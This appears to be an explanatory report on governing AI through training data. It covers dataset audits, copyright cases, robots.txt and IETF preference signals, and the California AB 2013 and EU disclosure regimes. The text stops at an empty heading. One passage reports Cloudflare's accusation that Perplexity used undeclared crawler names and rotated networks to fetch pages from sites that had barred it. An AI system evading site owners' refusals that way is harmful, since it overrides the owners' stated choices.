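# Regulating AI through its training data: transparency, provenance and consent

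## Why some want AI regulated through its training data

An AI model learns from its training data, which can include text, images, audio, video and, increasingly, the output of other models. Much AI regulation concerns what a finished system does, or how much computing power was used to build it. Since about 2021, a loose alliance of researchers, authors' groups, campaigners and legislators has argued that the law should also cover training data, with rules on what developers collect, whose permission they need and what they must tell the public. California and the European Union have each made some of these proposals law.

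### How developers gather it

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After billions of passages, the numbers encode patterns from the text. The model does not normally store the passages themselves, but Buick (2025) notes in *Copyright and AI training data* that models can sometimes reproduce training material nearly word for word, which researchers call memorization.

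Most training data comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has used a program called a crawler to visit and copy web pages since 2011, and its April 2021 archive held about 3.1 billion pages. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a smaller collection of higher-quality web text, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. Developers also buy licences from publishers and archives, and some train on what users type into or upload to the developers' services. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, also depends on people's work, because the model that generates it learned from that work.

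Critics of these practices ask for provenance, consent and transparency, and often conflate the three. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, how it was changed and on what terms others may use it. Consent is permission from the maker or the subject of the data. Transparency means telling outsiders what data the developer used. A company can provide any one of these without the others. It might license a newspaper archive and keep full records but tell nobody, or publish its whole dataset without having asked anyone in it for permission. The 2022 stewardship proposal by Jernite and colleagues and the audits by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, mostly concern provenance and consent, while California's AB 2013 and the EU's summary template concern transparency.

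### The people in the data

Much of the ethics case goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a dataset drawn from the whole web does not necessarily represent everyone. For example, OpenAI gathered the data for GPT-2 by following links posted by Reddit users, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can skew it further. The makers of one well-known web dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but Bender and colleagues expected it to also remove much writing by and for LGBTQ people, though they did not measure how much.

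"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a developer collects data without describing it and ends up with too much to describe afterwards. The paper argues that "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse", because nobody can trace a fault to its source or hold anyone to account for it. It recommends that developers set a budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document within it, which would rule out most training at web scale.

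*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examines LAION-400M, a dataset of about 414 million captioned images that volunteers extracted from Common Crawl. To remove bad captions, the dataset's makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tried CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28 and one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so the filter would have kept the false caption and discarded the true one.

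Searches for ordinary words, including "big" and "small", returned pornography, including scenes of rape. Of the 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. The figures for "Latina" and "nun" were 28% and 16%. The list included "hot" and "adult", so these shares surely count some innocent pictures, but the images the searches returned leave little doubt that the problem was real.

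The other worry is private information. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of a billion web addresses from Common Crawl, in which a classifier put 155 million in categories that EU data protection law treats as sensitive. People usually don't know that their information is in the training data. Someone can delete a photograph from a website and assume it is gone while several companies still have copies. LAION left it to whoever downloaded its dataset to remove such images.

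Birhane and colleagues could do the audit because LAION had published its data, and they gave it some credit for that. OpenAI did not publish the dataset behind CLIP, so it could not be audited in the same way. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the developers who are open take the criticism, which is a fairly good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### Authors, publishers and the courts

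Copyright holders have a more practical need to know which works a developer used. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty lawsuits against AI companies in the United States and points out that anyone who sues must first prove that the developer used the work. A publisher that would rather sell a licence needs the same information to open negotiations, and an author who wants to refuse permission needs to know which developers to refuse.

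Developers have been disclosing less about their training data. In 2023, OpenAI said only that it had trained GPT-4 on publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, and it cited competition and safety as its reasons for not saying more. Buick finds both reasons weak and reports a widespread suspicion that fear of lawsuits is a bigger reason. He cites an April 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which reported that many companies did not even keep internal records of their training data because the records could be used as evidence against them.

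How a rights holder can use this knowledge depends on the country. US courts excuse some unlicensed copying as fair use, after weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied that test to generative AI, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found the training fair, but the judge in the Meta case warned that such copying will often be illegal. He ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of market harm. The judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company's library of pirated books. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

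According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came on September 29, 2026, and the AI company lost. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. She also noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new.

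Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Rights holders think it should worry generative AI defendants, a reading Madigan (2026) puts in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and criticizes its handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The decision binds federal courts in a few eastern jurisdictions, and no appeals court has yet ruled on a generative model.

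As of late 2026, training on copyrighted work is neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal in the United States. The outcomes of cases so far have depended on where the developer got its copies, what it built with them and whether that harmed the market for the originals. A claimant who cannot learn the provenance of the copies is in a weak position, whatever the courts eventually decide about fair use.

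Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, by default unless the rights holder has opted out. Buick explains that the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act are meant to help rights holders enforce that opt-out, but he doubts that individual creators will gain much, because the duties don't fix the opt-out's own faults. He calls transparency "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right. He argues that disclosure, in any country, helps people enforce the rights they already have but changes little where the law gives them none.

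### Data, chips or models

Other proposals would regulate computing power ("compute") or the trained model. The best-known case for regulating compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). It assesses each ingredient of AI by how easily an outsider can detect it, measure it and keep people from using it, and by how few suppliers control it.

| Property | Compute | Training data | Trained model |
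|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability (how easily someone can withhold it) | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | High |

Sastry and colleagues' ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is solid. A cluster for training a large model consists of tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as a town and sits in a building visible in satellite images. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only one other company, ASML, produces. Two developers cannot use the same chip at once. Data has none of these features. Once someone has published a file, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". It also affects trained models,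 since anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them.

Supporters of regulating training data reply that a compute threshold doesn't measure what data a model was trained on. Suppose two developers use the same number of operations to train a model, one on licensed books and the other on pirated books and a few million medical records. A regulator who counts operations cannot tell the two models apart, and an author or patient cannot learn from the count whether their books or records were used.

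Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, criticise compute thresholds on grounds of capability rather than the rights of authors or data subjects. They argue that a small model with the right specialised data can match a far larger one while staying below any legal threshold. In their main example, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 at picking out described objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. This result on one narrow task does not prove that small models are dangerous, but it does show that size is a poor guide to specialised skill. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a rough proxy for capability.

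The US government had already partly accepted this view by making a compute threshold depend on the type of training data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

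The copy problem is a serious obstacle to withholding data from developers. It matters less for disclosure laws, which put a duty on the developers themselves, because the developers of large models are few and easy to find. The low score for detectability should trouble supporters of disclosure more. A regulator can estimate a data centre's capacity from its chips and power supply but has no comparable way to see from outside whether a list of training sources is complete.

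### Whether data rules reach dangerous capabilities

Some safety advocates also support data disclosure. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a US nonprofit known as LASST, filed a brief in July supporting AB 2013, which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging in court. LASST compares the law to an ingredient label. It argues that the public has an interest in knowing whether developers trained a chatbot on material linked to suicidal thinking, and whether a dataset contains child abuse images or personal details that a model might repeat to strangers. It also treats bias as a safety defect, giving the example of a diagnostic model that misses symptoms in younger patients because it was trained only on data from older ones.

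Two of the group's lawyers, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and could do so only because the dataset was open to them. This is a good example of why access to datasets matters, but AB 2013 provides only a general summary, which would not have shown the researchers the images. Rashkovich seems to accept this limit, calling transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

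These harms are serious, but debates about advanced AI focus mostly on others, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* complains that AB 2013 requires detail on trivial points, such as the date a developer began using a dataset, but not on whether the data includes information on biological weapons. Disclosure is still indirectly linked to these dangers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on a second brief, in which AI researchers and two policy groups warn that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination. Contamination occurs when a test's questions appear in the training data, so that the score no longer measures ability, and it can affect safety tests too.

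Rules written for the purpose could go further. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report all the biology-related data they train on. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, want to sort pathogen data into five levels by how much it would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and to control newly created data of the most dangerous kinds. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls of this general sort. The approach suits biology because some of the relevant data comes from a few laboratories and is not yet on the web. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, because models learn that skill from ordinary code that no one would think of restricting.

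Controls like these also conflict with the demand for openness. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that publishing details of training data would make it easier for careless or malicious people to build powerful models. Buick replies that this argument could be used to excuse almost any secrecy, and that protecting the model's parameters would do more good. Buick is probably right about most data, but Sutskever's worry is harder to dismiss for a list of the most useful pathogen datasets, which makes more sense to report confidentially to a regulator than to publish.

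Even perfect control of training data would leave some risks. Gupta and colleagues note that a deployed model can read new documents while it answers a question, so material missing from its training can still reach it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) attributes much of the risk to who is using the model, what they already know and whether they can get into a laboratory.

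## Recording where data came from and whether its owners agreed

Licensing, opt-outs and disclosure all require someone to keep track of where data came from and what its makers allowed. In 2022, members of BigScience designed an organisation to do this. BigScience was a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. It was training a large multilingual language model and did not want to rely mainly on whatever text a crawler had collected.

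### A chain of contracts

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out a data governance design that starts from eight values. People should be able to control whether their language data enters a public resource (autonomy, consent and contestation) and who can see their personal details (privacy). They should share in the benefits of its use (just rewards) and keep legal control of their work (licensing and attribution). Everyone should have equal access to language technology (inclusion, representation and non-discrimination). Local interpretations of these values take priority in local decisions (local knowledge), participants can revise the values over time (participation), and a duty to do no harm limits all the others (beneficence).

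Six kinds of actor then share the work, and one organisation can play several of these roles:

- **Data rights holders** have a legal claim over the text, as a novelist or a radio station might, and decide whether to share it.
- **Data providers**, such as archives, bring the text into the system.
- **Data hosts** store it and control access, ideally in the same region as the providers, so that they work under similar laws.
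- **Data modelers** use it to train models or do research.
- **Data helpers**, mostly lawyers and advocacy groups, check decisions against the law and the interests of the people affected.
- **The Data Stewardship Organization** gives the others a place to negotiate and supplies standard contracts and software, but is not a party to the contracts.

Restrictions "flow down" through these contracts, meaning each party must pass on the conditions it received and any it adds. If an archive allows only non-commercial research, the host must put that condition into its contract with the modeler. The modeler also promises not to pass on copies, and the host may require the modeler to fetch a fresh version of the dataset after a fixed period.

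The last two duties are meant to make deletion possible. Researchers usually want to all use the same dataset so that they can compare results, but then every old copy keeps material that people have since asked to remove. Jernite and colleagues point out that unredacted copies of open datasets can circulate for years.

Suppose a woman finds a post in which she described an illness in a host's collection of forum posts, and asks the host to remove it. The host checks her request against local law and norms, accepts it and deletes the post. A university that downloaded the collection in March still has the post, but its contract requires it to download a new version in September and stop using the old one. If everyone keeps to the contracts, the post will then be gone from both the host's collection and the university's.

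None of this changes a model that the university trained in June. The post has already influenced the model's parameters, and the model might still repeat some of it. To remove that influence with certainty, the university would have to retrain the model without the post, which the proposal does not require. If a host and a provider end their agreement, the draft contract requires both to stop using the data within 14 days and then delete it, but "already completed or created Derived Work" is unaffected. The contract defines derived work as any artifact created using the data, which surely includes a trained model. BigScience also intended its model for public use and released it as BLOOM in July 2022. People who download a model are not necessarily party to any contract about its data.

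The draft has other problems. It describes the provider's licence as irrevocable and perpetual, yet lets either side end the agreement with 60 days' notice. It rules out fees, so the "just rewards" amount to little more than access to the results. It also allows a provider to choose a Creative Commons licence, which lets the host publish the data for anyone to copy, so a later removal request would have little effect.

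It is unclear how much of the design BigScience used. When the paper came out, participants had agreed on the values and built an annotated catalogue of language sources, and the data governance group had grown from about 10 people to more than 50. The contract was still at version 0.1. Jernite and colleagues call the legal agreements one of the most difficult hurdles. They report no signed contract and no completed removal, so their paper gives no evidence that the chain they designed works.

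Even a working chain would bind only those who signed up to it. A company that found the same forum post in Common Crawl would owe the host nothing under it.

### Missing and mistaken licences

Most public datasets have no such contracts behind them. At best, they have a licence attached by whoever compiled them. For *The Data Provenance Initiative*, the first large audit by the initiative of that name, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators searched the original paper, the code repository and the hosting sites for a licence that the creators had chosen for the data itself.

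The sites where developers look for datasets listed no licence for about 70% of them (72% on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code). A team of lawyers and volunteers then searched for the licences and still found none for 31%. So most of the missing information existed somewhere, but the team had to read roughly 500 papers to trace the original sources of the text.

The figures for wrong licences are harder to interpret. Mahari and colleagues report that the licence category was too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, but these counts include datasets for which the site listed no licence and the annotators found a restriction. Most of the 66% of Hugging Face licences they report as being in the wrong category are also blanks. A blank is less misleading than a wrong label because it should at least make a careful developer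 hesitate.

In the audit's table, of the 432 datasets that the annotators classed as closed to commercial use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to it, GitHub 58 and Papers with Code 7. This usually seems to happen because people mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The counts also depend on the annotators' disputed decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its output, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms may not bind someone who obtained the output from a third party.

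Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a "Data Provenance Card", a structured list of each dataset's sources, creators and licences. When a developer merges several collections, the tool can join their cards. This would prevent much of the information loss that happens when datasets are repackaged.

Even a correct licence doesn't prove that the people who wrote the text consented to its use. It records what the dataset's creator allows, and creators often gather text that other people wrote on Wikipedia, Reddit or Twitter. Mahari and colleagues observe that most dataset creators seem to assume that they alone own the dataset.

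### What websites permit

For text taken directly from the web, the closest thing to a record of permission is usually robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages each named crawler may visit. It dates from the mid-1990s, when site owners mainly wanted to manage search engines, and compliance is voluntary. Many sites also publish terms of service, which can set more detailed conditions and may be enforceable in court, but most crawlers do not read them.

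*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how websites' robots.txt files and terms of service had changed. The study covered about 14,000 web domains from three large public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from Common Crawl. Roughly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the researchers collected monthly snapshots from January 2016 to April 2024 from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages.

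The researchers measured text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A token counted as fully restricted if its website barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers from the whole site. This definition is broad, since a site that blocked only OpenAI would count.

| Share of tokens | Mid-2023 or a year before the end | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully restricted by robots.txt, whole datasets | About 1% | 5–7% |
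| Fully restricted by robots.txt, most important domains | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| Restricted by terms of service, whole datasets | Lower (terms against crawling rose 26–53% in relative terms over the year) | 45–55% |

The rise in robots.txt restrictions began directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, the names sites can block to refuse those companies' AI crawling. Part of the rise may therefore come from owners who already objected but had no name to block. News sites changed most. Among the most important domains, fully restricted sites held nearly 45% of the news text in April 2024, up from 3% a year before. The terms-of-service figures are much less certain, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for RefinedWeb.

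Restrictions also varied widely by crawler. In the most important part of C4, sites holding 25.9% of tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler, 4.9% for Cohere and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think that many site owners hadn't heard of the smaller crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date, so these figures shouldn't be read as a ranking of whom owners trust. About 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says are not its own, but didn't bar ClaudeBot, the crawler it does use.

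A website's terms of service and its robots.txt file often conflict. A local newspaper's terms might forbid commercial AI training but allow university research, while its robots.txt, written years ago, bars crawlers only from the search page. An AI company's crawler could then copy every article while complying with the file. If the editor responded by barring all crawlers, the site would also turn away researchers and search engines. No version of the file would match the newspaper's terms, because robots.txt lets a site block crawlers by name but not by purpose.

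Longpre and colleagues report that 35.1% of cases had terms against crawling but no robots.txt, while 20.3% had a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. The first figure probably includes sites whose robots.txt restricts nothing, because the same study found that almost every important domain had the file by 2024. Either way, a developer who checked only one of the two documents would often be wrong about whether a site restricted crawling.

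The owner of a site without restrictions has not necessarily agreed to anything. Longpre and colleagues record refusals and explicitly decline to say whether a missing robots.txt or restriction implies consent, so it would be wrong to describe the unrestricted 93–95% of tokens as text whose owners had given permission.

Some of those refusals also cut off academics and archivists, although the dispute is mostly between publishers and AI companies. Site owners tired of listing AI companies one by one may bar every crawler, or bar Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to stop developers from getting the text second-hand. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, in many fields besides AI.

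### Blocking and compliance since 2024

The audit's figures are now more than two and a half years old. It forecast that a further 2–4% of tokens across the three datasets would become fully restricted by April 2025. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects newer measurements, but these mostly count crawler traffic, so they don't show whether the forecast was right. They do show why site owners might want to block more. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, counts how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. In mid-2026, Google's crawlers requested about 5 pages per visitor. Anthropic's requested 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 in July 2025 and under 2,000 in July 2026. The measure misses some visitors who arrive from apps, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap between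 the two companies.

By June 2026, training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare had classified, and crawlers with mixed purposes accounted for more than 36%. Mixed crawlers are hard to refuse. Chowdhury notes that Google's main crawler serves both its search engine and its AI products, so a site that depends on Google for readers cannot block it. GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly block and the one they most often explicitly allow.

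Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance by AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally comply. Some apparent violations come from spoofing, in which a scraper uses a well-known crawler's name, so a company that did nothing wrong can appear responsible in a website's logs. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that bots obeyed selectively in an experiment comparing their behaviour under a permissive file and stricter ones. One of the stricter files asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another opened only part of the site, and the strictest barred most bots entirely.

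The best-known accusation dates from August 2025, when Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undeclared crawler names and rotated between networks to fetch pages from sites that barred its declared crawler. The report concerned retrieval, where a system reads pages to answer a user's question, and does not prove that Perplexity trained on them. Longpre and colleagues had already noted similar accusations against several developers. They suspected that some companies applied opt-outs to training but not to live retrieval, a distinction that many site owners would not accept.

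### Newer signals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to give site owners a way to state the purposes for which their content may be used. Its *AI Preferences (aipref)* page records that the IETF approved a working group in January 2025, with specifications due that August. In July the group seemed close to agreement. *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), published by Open Future, the organisation behind the original proposal, reported that a design meeting had largely validated the approach, with two issues outstanding.

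Then many new participants joined and the agreement broke down. In the IETF's *AI Preferences* slides from November 2025, the chairs reported that the group's last call, its final check for consensus, had failed, and they moved the target to August 2026. By March the group had removed many of the contentious terms, but IETF (2026) minutes record a chair's complaint that little happened between meetings. In the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), one participant wanted to mention exceptions for academic research and accessibility to reassure cautious libraries and universities, but another objected that writing exceptions went beyond the group's charter. Leaving out the exceptions could repeat the harm that robots.txt already causes researchers.

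The group missed its August target too. The September draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. It has three categories of use: training a generative model, using a page as input to one, and search. A site could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training and allow search. If the site leaves out a category, its preference for that category is "unknown", so silence is not treated as permission. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

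One disputed section would require anyone who distributes a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data. This resembles Jernite and colleagues' idea of conditions that flow down, but without a contract. Keller and Thomson state that the specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference. In early November 2026, people on the IETF mailing list were still circulating issues that needed proposals, along with a poll about another meeting in February 2027.

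Other projects try to make refusal enforceable. In September 2026, a second IETF group adopted Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets a crawler sign its requests so that a website can verify which company sent them. This would deal with spoofing but does not cover permission. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has tested a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each page. It also announced that, from September 15, 2026, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising at newly added sites. Owners of those sites would then have to act to allow training crawlers on these pages, whereas owners usually have to act to block them.

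Chowdhury objects that a site must route its traffic through a particular company to get this protection, and proposes a file called terms.txt, which the site's own server would enforce. The file can set different conditions, including a price, for search, training, archiving and research. In tests, the checks added less than a millisecond to each request. But a crawler that doesn't identify itself can still take any public page, and Chowdhury accepts that no web protocol can control what a developer does with a page after copying it.

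## What the California and EU disclosure laws require and have produced

The owner of a web page that a developer has copied usually cannot find out whether the page was used to train a model. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act each require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requires a list of individual works. California lets developers write the summary in their own words, while the EU supplies a form.

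### AB 2013's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, including individuals and government agencies as well as companies, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A substantial modification includes any new version or update that materially changes how the system works, according to Perkins Coie, another law firm. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and offers the result to the public may therefore have to publish its own training data summary.

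The law's main provision, *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law), gave developers until January 1, 2026 to post summaries for systems released since January 1, 2022. They must now post one before each new release, even if the system is free. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the law covers nearly every well-known chatbot. PPC Land notes that it also covers models few people still use.

The law, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, lists twelve topics for the summary:

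1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
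9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether it is still going on
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Five of these topics need only a yes or a no, and for a model trained on the web the answer about copyright is obviously yes. The first topic could reveal much more, but the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term, so one developer might name 200 publishers and another might write "publicly available websites". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a dataset's name and a range of dates to check, but the law does not entitle her to search for the drawing.

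AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defence and available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies or for trade secrets.

The law sets no penalty of its own. The most likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general treat a breach of almost any law as an unlawful business practice. Courts can order a company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If one missing summary counts as one violation, the penalty is negligible for a large developer, so the order to comply matters more. Private claimants can sue under the same law only if they have lost money or property, which an author would struggle to prove from a vague summary.

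### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes property without compensation, and that it is too vague to follow.

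The speech claim depends largely on how the courts classify a training-data summary. Courts are usually hostile to laws that force people to speak, but less so when the speech is commercial, and least so when it is plain fact about a product. Bonta told the appeals court that the summaries help consumers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Commercial speech is not limited to offers to sell, according to a friend-of-the-court brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also backs the law, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers. That is probably true, but it may not help California much, because a summary meant for citizens looks less like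 a product label.

xAI can base its property claim on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is also a fairly close precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. That ruling should worry supporters who compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. This is a good point about fairness but a weaker legal argument, because a selection of material can be a trade secret even if each item in it is public.

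xAI's claims also pull against each other. A sentence naming web pages, licensed news and synthetic data would tell a competitor almost nothing, so the property claim is strong only if AB 2013 requires much more than that. But in its January motion, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) describes, xAI also argued that the law is too vague. CAIDP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which suggests that other developers could make enough sense of it.

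On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but found that xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual in content, size or how xAI cleaned them. As Mondaq explains, he decided only that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling upholding a state AI transparency law.

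xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the argument on November 18, 2026, and Popular AI found no published decision as of November 28. xAI wants the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI alone, so a win would not directly release other developers, though they would surely bring their own cases.

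### The EU's form

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. In 2024, the European Commission consulted on what "sufficiently detailed" should mean and received more than 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*. It published a template for the summary on July 24, 2025, nine days before the requirement took effect.

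The template is a six-page form in three sections. In the first section, the developer identifies itself and the model and picks a size range for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The second section covers sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

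The template protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about some sources than others. A developer must name the large public datasets it used and the models that generated its synthetic data. For data licensed from rights holders, it need only disclose that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets only if their existence is already public. The lack of detail about licensed data probably matters little to whoever signed the licence, but an author whose publisher licensed a whole catalogue may not know their work was included and cannot find out from the summary.

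The strictest rule covers crawled websites. Developers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 2 million domains would list the 200,000 from which it took the most content. A local newspaper ranked 300,000th would not appear, even if the crawler had copied every article. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about how far the rule extends, but on any reading developers must name some of the domains they crawled.

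Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, had drafted its own blueprint for the template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it says the Commission adopted the blueprint's categories of sources but "watered down" the detail, replacing precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets with broad ranges. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and developers may add more.

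The first summaries support Open Future's point about size. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared eleven models in July 2026 and found six in the top band for text, five in the middle band and none in the lowest. The top band included both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The models differed much more in their answers about sources. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six kinds of data that Maynard compared, while the makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, reported using only public datasets.

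Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the time they put a new model on the EU market. For models already on the market at that date, they have until August 2, 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026.

### Grading the first summaries

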